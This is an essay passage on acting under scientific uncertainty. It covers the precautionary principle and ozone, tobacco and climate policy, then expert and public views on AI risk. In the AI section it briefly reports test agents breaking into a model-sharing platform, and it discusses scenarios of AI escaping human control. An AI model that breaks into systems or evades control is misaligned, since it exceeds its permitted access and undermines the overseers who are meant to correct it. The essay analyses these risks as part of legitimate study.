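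### The precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This follows from the action threshold, because full certainty is necessary only when the threshold is 100 percent. The weak form rules out the common bad argument that uncertainty justifies inaction, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how much to spend.

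The strong form reverses the burden of proof. As Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues describe it, an activity should stop unless someone can show it has no harmful consequences. Taken literally, this would ban almost everything, since nobody can prove anything is completely harmless.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. Closing nuclear power stations prevents accidents but may lead people to burn more coal. Lengthy drug trials keep dangerous medicines off the market but delay medicines that would save lives. The strong principle therefore forbids both the activity and the precaution. Sunstein thinks people find it a clear guide only because they notice some risks and overlook others. He has no such objection to the weak form.

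We can include the risks of a precaution in the action threshold. If the precaution has a probability *q* of causing another loss *M*, it is worth taking when:

*p* > (*C* + *qM*) / (*eL*)

If the town's £1 million barrier had a 10 percent chance of diverting water onto farmland and causing £20 million of damage, the threshold would rise from 2 to 6 percent. Taking Sunstein's point into account means the town must be more certain before it builds the barrier, but it can still reach a decision.

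Defenders of the principle have tried to save a stronger version. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would restrict it to cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people have little to gain by taking the chance. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires consistency, so that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it is meant to prevent. This rules out the paralysis that Sunstein describes. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes, so he partly agrees with these defenders.

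Another defence is that the main alternative, weighing costs against benefits, has a poor record. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues cite a study by Ackerman and colleagues which found that cost-benefit analysis would have blocked limits on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, and those limits probably saved many lives. This is a good reason to allow for mistakes in estimates of costs and benefits, but a rule that ignores costs would also lead to mistakes.

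### What if nobody can defend a probability?

All these calculations need a probability, and sometimes nobody can justify one. For such cases, Jeffrey discusses minimax, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The town's worst outcome is £100 million of damage without the original barrier, and £50 million of damage plus the price of the barrier with it. Under minimax, the town should therefore build the barrier at any price below £50 million, even if the flood is almost impossible. Jeffrey calls the rule extremely pessimistic, and here it leads to the same choice as being certain that the flood will come.

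A milder rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, minimises the greatest possible regret. Regret is how much worse off you are than if you had known the outcome in advance. If the town pays a price *C* to build and there is no flood, its regret is *C*. If it doesn't build and there is a flood, its regret is 50 − *C*. It should therefore build if the price is below £25 million, the same threshold it would use if it put the chance of a flood at 50 percent. The town can follow either rule without stating a probability, but it still acts as if it had chosen one.

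Often the town only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If experts' estimates range from 5 to 60 percent, they disagree widely, but every estimate is high enough to justify a barrier with a 2 percent threshold. If the estimates range from 0.5 to 30 percent, as they might for a new danger such as advanced AI, the threshold falls inside the range. The town could then look for a cheaper barrier. One that cost £250,000 and worked equally well would have a threshold of 0.5 percent, so even the most optimistic expert would have no reason to oppose it. The town could also take reversible steps, such as a temporary ban on building by the river.

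Surprises that nobody has thought of are harder to include. Lewandowsky, Ballard and Pancost describe an argument by Parker and Risbey that we can judge how likely such surprises are without knowing what they will be. They are more likely in complex systems that have produced surprises before, and in systems under conditions that are new to them. This may justify a larger margin of safety for the climate than for a well-understood river. But it doesn't show how large the margin should be, and the precaution could itself cause a surprise.

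## Did governments wait for scientific certainty before acting?

Governments don't always wait for certainty. In 1987 they agreed to halve the production of some profitable chemicals before scientists could show that they had damaged the ozone layer. Governments did little about smoking for roughly a decade after the evidence became strong. They have set goals on climate change and fallen short of them while the evidence has become overwhelming.

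### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because the chlorine survives the reaction, a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer.

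The United States used almost half of the world's CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how a senior executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis that CFCs harm the ozone layer was "purely speculative". American shoppers nevertheless cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, a standard well short of proof. A year later the agency banned most CFC sprays. The ban cost little because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants worked just as well. In 1982, when the danger seemed to be receding, members of the American delegation to international talks said they wouldn't have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since.

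*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the springtime losses that became known as the ozone hole. Models had suggested that ozone would change little for at least another decade. Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine, but other researchers proposed natural causes, such as changes in the winds. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Synthesis of the Reports* (1999), nobody in 1985 could unequivocally tell ozone loss due to CFCs from natural variation.

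Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, when scientists were still investigating the ozone hole from aircraft. The treaty called for a freeze on CFCs and then a 50% cut by 1998. The scientists' findings, which pointed to chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the hole, came out only in October, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Sunstein credits a 1988 review by the Ozone Trends Panel with helping to bring about the treaty, but that review appeared six months after the signing.

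The new evidence did help strengthen the treaty. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused to stop making CFCs because the science did "not point to the need for dramatic" cuts. Later that month, the panel reported that ozone had fallen by up to 3 percent since 1969 over some densely populated areas. DuPont called for a complete phase-out the following week, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter in Edward Parson's history of the treaty, links the spread of calls for complete elimination to the findings on ozone loss.

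Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives more of the credit to companies. He points out that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not require any particular policy, so DuPont could have kept defending the 1987 limits. But the company reversed its position within days of the report, and its managers later said the science had persuaded them. The science therefore probably influenced governments partly by changing what companies were willing to accept.

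### Why uncertain science was enough

The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer deaths up to 2165. Assuming the treaty would bring those benefits if the theory was right and none if it was wrong, the action threshold is 21 / 3,575, or about 0.6 percent. If the agency overstated the benefits tenfold, the threshold is about 6 percent. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion and the threshold about 1.5 percent. Sunstein quotes an official who recalled that a similar study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute within the Reagan administration, "despite the scientific and economic uncertainties".

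The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, disputes this success story in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, arguing that the threat was much less serious than people claimed and that the costs were substantial. But Sunstein gives worldwide estimates of $235 billion in costs and $459 billion in benefits to fisheries, farming and materials. On those figures, the treaty would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented no skin cancer.

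Others think the agreement was easy because there were few producers and cheap substitutes. Grundmann notes in *Ozone and climate governance* that five companies in four countries dominated production. CFCs mattered little to some of them, providing only 0.5 percent of turnover at the German company Hoechst. American producers complained that the spray-can ban had given their European rivals an advantage. A treaty would create a world market for substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests helped shape the agreement.

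Substitutes for CFCs may not have been ready. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont identified the leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But manufacturers stopped working on substitutes around 1981 because they expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. They still had to test the chemicals for toxicity, find a cheap way to make them and redesign equipment to use them.

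*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) concludes that the treaty itself stimulated this work. In Dugoua's 2021 working paper, patents mentioning 14 possible substitutes were rare before 1987, with no upward trend. After the treaty, they rose by about 400 percent relative to patents on other industrial chemicals, although a different statistical method gave 135 percent. The rise was gradual over several years, whereas patents should have jumped immediately after the signing if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

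This is good evidence against a secret stockpile of inventions. It is weaker evidence that the treaty caused the research, because the findings on the ozone hole followed within months and would have led companies to expect stricter rules anyway. Still, cheap substitutes are a much better explanation for spray cans than for refrigerators. In March 1988, DuPont was still hoping to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, a way to discourage free riding that players in the threshold games did not have.

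### Tobacco

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely to be smokers than other patients. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill then followed thousands of British doctors and reported in 1954 that heavier smokers died of lung cancer more often. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who advised the tobacco industry, objected that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer.

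In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a gene causes every case, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 5 percent of non-smokers carry it, at least 45 percent of smokers must, and a gene carried by 15 percent of non-smokers would have to be carried by an impossible 135 percent of smokers. Nobody had found a gene or anything else that came close to explaining the difference.

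Governments responded slowly to the evidence on smoking. In March 1956, Britain's health minister promised to keep the public informed, and the tobacco industry replied the same day that the evidence was conflicting and incomplete. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965. American packets carried a warning from 1966, two years after the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, published a report on smoking. An international tobacco treaty took effect only in 2005.

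The tobacco industry had worked to maintain doubt about whether smoking was dangerous. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the six largest American manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, which offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes a 1963 document by the chief lawyer of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson as evidence that top executives knew smoking was dangerous.

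Six years later, someone at the same company, probably in marketing, wrote a proposal for advertisements that would answer critics of smoking. The author wrote that "doubt is our product" and called it "the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the document, which is now in an archive of industry documents at the University of California, San Francisco. In 1972 a vice president of the industry's lobbying group described its approach as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*.

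The 1969 author assumed that people who were sure of the science would turn against cigarettes, which contradicts the claim that firmer science lowers concern. This is only a marketer's opinion, but the company took it seriously enough to develop the advertisements and test them on focus groups. When smokers later sued, tobacco companies told the opposite story. To put the blame on smokers alone, they argued that "everyone knew but no one had proof", in the words of the historian Robert Proctor in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007).

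In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a few prominent physicists helped spread similar doubts about acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change, mainly because they feared government regulation. Relatives of one of the physicists, William Nierenberg, dispute the book's account of a 1983 climate report he oversaw. They say the report reflected what its scientific committee thought at the time. In his review of the book, Grundmann accepted much of its evidence but objected that Oreskes and Conway assume policy would follow from the science if nobody interfered.

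I think Grundmann's objection also holds for tobacco. The memos show what companies intended, but not how many years of delay they achieved. Some delay would have been likely even if the companies had been honest, because more than 40 percent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, nicotine is addictive, governments earned a lot from tobacco taxes, and politicians from tobacco-growing states defended their farmers.

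### Demands for proof

In 2008 the sociologist William Freudenburg and colleagues described a more general tactic, which they called "Scientific Certainty" Argumentation Methods, or SCAMs. Most scientific findings are probabilities, so someone can always ask for more proof. If regulators may act only when the evidence is unambiguous, a company can postpone most rules, often for decades, and keep selling its product without ever showing that it is safe. Lewandowsky and colleagues similarly argue that continuing to emit greenhouse gases is a decision too, even though people often treat it as doing nothing.

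A demand for more evidence may also be sincere, and sometimes it is correct. One way to judge whether it is sincere is to see what people do once they get the evidence. DuPont promised in 1974 to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. Fourteen years later it agreed to stop, though by then it also expected to sell the substitutes. In 1954 a vice president of the cigarette company Philip Morris said that it would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product harmed customers, but the company still sells cigarettes.

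In a memo around 2002, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz warned the party's politicians that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to believe the science was settled. He told the politicians to "make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Like the tobacco marketer, Luntz expected certainty to raise concern.

### Climate change

Governments began acting on climate change before the science was certain. In 1992, when the IPCC had said only that humans were capable of warming the planet, more than 180 countries signed a UN convention on preventing dangerous climate change. In 1997, two years after the IPCC found that the "balance of evidence" suggested a human influence, they agreed in Kyoto on binding emissions cuts averaging 5 percent for richer countries.

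But these commitments were weak. The United States kept binding limits out of the 1992 convention and never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set no limits for China or India. The panel has since called human influence "unequivocal", yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments aim to keep warming well below 2 degrees, but UNEP estimated in 2025 that their existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees by the end of the century.

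The costs help to explain why. According to Sunstein, prominent analyses suggested that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States much more than the country would gain, even if everyone complied. On those estimates, the action threshold would be above 100 percent, so a government that trusted them and cared only about its own country would refuse to join even if it were completely certain of the science. Magraw (2008), then head of an environmental law organisation, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. Sunstein acknowledges that other economists estimated larger benefits, and thinks a better-designed agreement would be in the world's interest. But his explanation depends on what American politicians believed at the time.

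Governments also seem to demand more proof when action would cost them more. In the 1980s, Britain and other European countries called the ozone science speculative and wanted to "wait and learn", while the United States pressed for deep cuts. Their positions largely reversed on climate change. Britain had a large CFC exporter to protect, whereas the United States had already given up most CFC aerosol sprays and later faced much larger costs from cutting greenhouse gases. If each government had applied the same standard of evidence to both problems, the governments that were cautious about ozone should also have been cautious about climate change.

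Cutting greenhouse gases means changing how people produce energy, travel, farm and heat their homes, which gives many more groups a reason to resist than phasing out CFCs did. Grundmann adds that governments could phase out CFCs completely, while there is no agreement on a single climate policy or on exactly how much warming to expect. International politics has also changed since the Montreal Protocol, when, Carbon Brief notes, the United States was widely seen as the dominant superpower and favoured action. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026 as the presidency changed hands, although climate science had not become less certain.

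| | Ozone | Tobacco | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1974 hypothesis | 1950 studies of patients | 1896 calculation of warming from carbon dioxide |
| Strong evidence of the cause | 1987–1988, for the Antarctic hole | Mid-1950s | 1995–2007 |
| Binding action | 1978 American spray ban; 1987 treaty | 1965–1971 warnings and advertising bans; 2005 treaty | 1997 treaty, in force from 2005 |
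| Expected cost | Low | Lost sales, jobs and tax revenue | High, across the whole economy |
| Main opponents | CFC producers, Britain and France | Cigarette companies, tobacco-growing regions | Fossil fuel companies, many industries, some governments |
| Result | Emissions down by over 95 percent | Large fall in smoking in rich countries, after long delays | Emissions still above 1990 levels |

### What about false alarms?

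The ozone treaty shows that governments can act without certainty, and the other two cases show that strong evidence isn't always enough to make them act. But we can't tell from three cases how much difference certainty usually makes. The ozone problem was cheaper to solve and involved fewer companies, and either difference might explain why governments acted sooner. The three cases are also famous because the dangers were real, so they make waiting look foolish and leave out the false alarms, where acting early would look foolish.

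In 1976, the US government began a swine flu vaccination campaign without knowing whether a pandemic would come. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey had died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Health officials thought a new pandemic was possible, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Later research put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

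Preparing was still reasonable, since even a small chance of another 1918 justified spending money on a vaccine. But in a 1978 review for the government, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg argued that officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it. Officials could have stored the doses and waited to see whether the virus spread. When vaccinations began in October, there was still no sign that it had.

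## How settled is the science of AI risk, and how worried is the public?

People who judge the risks of AI must assess some dangers that might never arrive, as officials planning for swine flu did in 1976, but they have plenty of evidence about others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud already harm people every day. AI systems also do things their makers never wanted, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. People disagree about how common and how harmful such events are, but few deny that they happen.

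Other claims go far beyond anything observed. Some researchers think that AI systems could permanently escape human control, that this could end in human extinction, and that it could happen within years. A break-in by AI agents makes loss of control somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show that a future system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

### What the experts disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme about technology. The guests reached 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers. In 82 percent of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The figure was 37 percent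 for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships.

Yet the two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep pace with new dangers, with AI assistants, for example, blocking manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superhuman AI forever would be like writing the most complex program in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.

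Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, points to users who became less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her figures, but questions whether feeling better because of an artificial partner is the kind of good that matters. More data on loneliness wouldn't settle that disagreement. Better evidence could in principle settle the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy, though some of it may come too late to be useful.

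Koçak and colleagues may underestimate how much values matter to the dispute over extinction. About three quarters of the conclusions in their collection depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and language models had to infer. Speakers left out value judgements more often than any other type of premise. The guests on one technology podcast are also an unusual sample of experts. However, an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and their views moved only slightly closer.

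### How far apart the forecasts are

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. They still put five risks above 10 percent if companies and governments took practical precautions, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, extreme concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment.

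The study behind these figures counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, so an expert who expects a very expensive cyberattack could give a high probability while considering extinction almost impossible. The figures are also averages, which don't show how much the experts disagreed. For the risk that AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, the average was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 16.9 to 26.4. If 100 experts rated that risk, an interval this wide would imply a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points among their answers. Some would then have answered close to zero and others 50 percent or more, even after reading one another's reasons.

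A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher estimates than the rest.

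| Question | Who answered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 | Experts in the Delphi study | 21.5% (mean) |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Extinction from AI this century | Forecasters in an earlier tournament | About 3% |

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can change by years in a single revision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" on 10 November 2026. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence for the change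 was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The sharp revision may be justified, but the science isn't settled if a forecast can move this much based largely on one estimate.

In the science of AI risk, evidence about future systems is missing, experts disagree, and their numerical estimates vary widely. The science of human-caused warming no longer has these uncertainties.

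### How worried the public is

Many Americans worry about extinction from AI even though the science is not settled. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair if "a risk" can mean a small one. The pollsters asked how concerned people were that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, and someone can be very concerned about something they think has a 2 percent chance of happening.

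Most Americans also think AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In that poll, 64 percent of adults said so, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same in a February survey, with 63 percent saying too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

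Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned, which lets us see how concern has changed. Pew reports the answers in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
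| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, as Roser notes, but the 2022 result was nearly the same, so the wording probably doesn't explain the later jump. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. People may have reacted to the product, the warnings or the news coverage of both, and the polls can't separate these. The jump didn't follow a scientific finding that settled how dangerous AI is.

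Since 2023, AI has become much more capable and familiar, but the share of people who are more concerned than excited has barely moved. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026. Using AI does not seem to have made the public more or less worried, at least on Pew's measure.

Other measures have moved more. In a yearly poll by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup says attitudes had been improving for two years before that. The two polls don't contradict each other, because someone who has always been more concerned than excited about AI can still change their mind about whether it does more harm than good. But people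 could find a poll question to support either the claim that concern is rising or the claim that it is falling.

These polls show that many people worry about a danger on which experts are divided, but not that the division causes the worry or that people would worry less if the experts agreed. The public may not know how divided the experts are. Someone who has heard three famous scientists warn of extinction may assume that most of their colleagues agree.

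### Do people who know more about AI worry less?

AI experts are much less worried than the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had presented or published at AI conferences. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

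The difference depends on the subject, though:

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Expect AI to mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

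Experts worry as much as the public about bias and inaccurate information, which are among the best-documented problems with AI. They were also about as likely to fear that the government would regulate AI too little (56 percent of experts and about 60 percent of the public). If knowledge simply calmed people, experts should be less worried than the public about these issues too.

The two groups also differ in much more than knowledge. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to choose a career in it, and 76 percent of the experts expected to benefit from AI personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. The experts resemble the residents of the invented town who know the research on the leaking chemical but also work at the plant. Where experts work seems to matter. Among those at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly,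 compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. This shows that people with similar expertise can judge the same companies very differently, though it doesn't prove that salaries shape opinions, since sceptics may prefer to work at universities.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who understand AI less are generally more willing to use it, apparently because it seems magical to them. Differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity did not explain the result.

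Willingness to use AI is also a poor guide to concern. Americans under 30 use AI more than older Americans do, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48 percent of them expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Wealthy countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of using AI.

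Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* says that Americans see more risk in AI "as the public learns more". The group, which campaigns for medical research, asked the same question in 2020, 2024 and 2026, and the share who saw AI mainly as a risk rose. But the trend alone can't show that learning more about AI caused the rise. People might have become more worried because of layoffs or a film.

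Kestin and Soares studied learning more directly. In March 2026, Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a physics teacher there, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 of the about 180 people who attended.

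| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers were the most likely to become more worried. They also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people whose estimates rose more tended to gain more confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that certainty calms people, although becoming surer of one's own views is different from hearing that scientists agree.

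The event had no comparison group, and its audience was unusual. The average estimate was already about 50 percent beforehand, far above the researchers' 16.2 percent. People who had just spent an hour listening to Soares, who also co-wrote the study, may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Although Kestin raised objections, the newcomers mainly heard a persuasive case for one side. An hour with Yann LeCun might have lowered their estimates just as much. The two self-described experts who lowered their estimates are too few to support any conclusion about experts in general.

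Before the event, people's familiarity with the topic had no significant relationship with how likely they thought a disaster was, at least in this audience.

### Worried, but about other things first

People often worry about AI without giving it much attention or priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as less important than unemployment, war, mental health and climate change, although around 60 percent of people in various polls worry about losing control of AI. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

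AI's ranking has probably risen since then. By the 2026 election year, it was one of the subjects overshadowing climate change in American politics. But people can give AI a high priority over jobs or electricity bills without ever voting because of the risk of extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Having to choose between, for example, messages about layoffs, children's safety, biological weapons and extinction kept people from rating everything as important.

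Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth.

The test shows which messages are stronger than others, but not how strong any of them is. Even if all 18 messages would persuade someone to sign a petition, one theme would still rank last. Participants also didn't have to sign or write anything. In the focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw them as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme may therefore not be the one that gets people to contact a politician.

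Trippenbach and colleagues say warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their own results count against the first reason. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, and messages about children did very well even though people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves.

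Lack of personal experience fits the results better. Parents can picture a child confiding in a chatbot, and most adults know someone who has lost a job. The researchers use this idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed opinions. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many of them remembered the Second World War.

A simpler explanation is that many people may consider extinction unlikely and unemployment likely, as most AI researchers seem to. If so, they could reasonably find messages about jobs more compelling without any psychological barrier.

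### What the climate comparison gets right

Those three reasons resemble the barriers that Stoknes blamed for public indifference to climate change, especially doom and distance. They also have the same weakness, since barriers to worrying can't be very strong if 73 percent of Americans are concerned about human survival. At most, they help explain why people who worry about extinction still put other problems first.

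The climate record gives AI researchers little reason to fear that firmer evidence of danger will make the public care less, because American concern about climate change recovered while the science kept getting firmer. The evidence on AI supports that fear even less, because concern about AI jumped in 2023 while the science was still unsettled.

It is also unclear whether firmer science would confirm the early warnings about AI. Climate research mostly did so for climate change, but AI research might show that advanced systems are easier to control than people feared. If so, it would be reasonable, not paradoxical, for the public to become less concerned.

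Climate campaigners can also tell people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, but AI researchers have no such figure for the chance of extinction. They come closer to agreement on priorities. A researcher who puts the chance at 3 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent could both sign the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 percent of American voters agreed with that statement. Researchers could test whether expert agreement matters to the public by giving randomly chosen people the same warning with different figures for how many AI experts endorse it, then measuring their worry and willingness to pay for precautions.

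Trust in scientists may also affect concern about AI differently from concern about the climate. Someone who distrusts climate scientists has a reason to worry less about the climate, because those scientists give the warnings. AI scientists give warnings too, but they also build the technology, so someone who distrusts them may worry more. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans to rate scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities. In 2025, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general and 3.62 for climate scientists in 2023. AI scientists' lowest score, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences.

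Party politics deserves the most attention in this comparison, because cues from politicians influenced American opinion on climate change more than the science did. Walter and colleagues found that liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher on average than conservatives did. For AI science, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology explained 31 percent of the variation in views of climate science but 2 percent for AI in 2025. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

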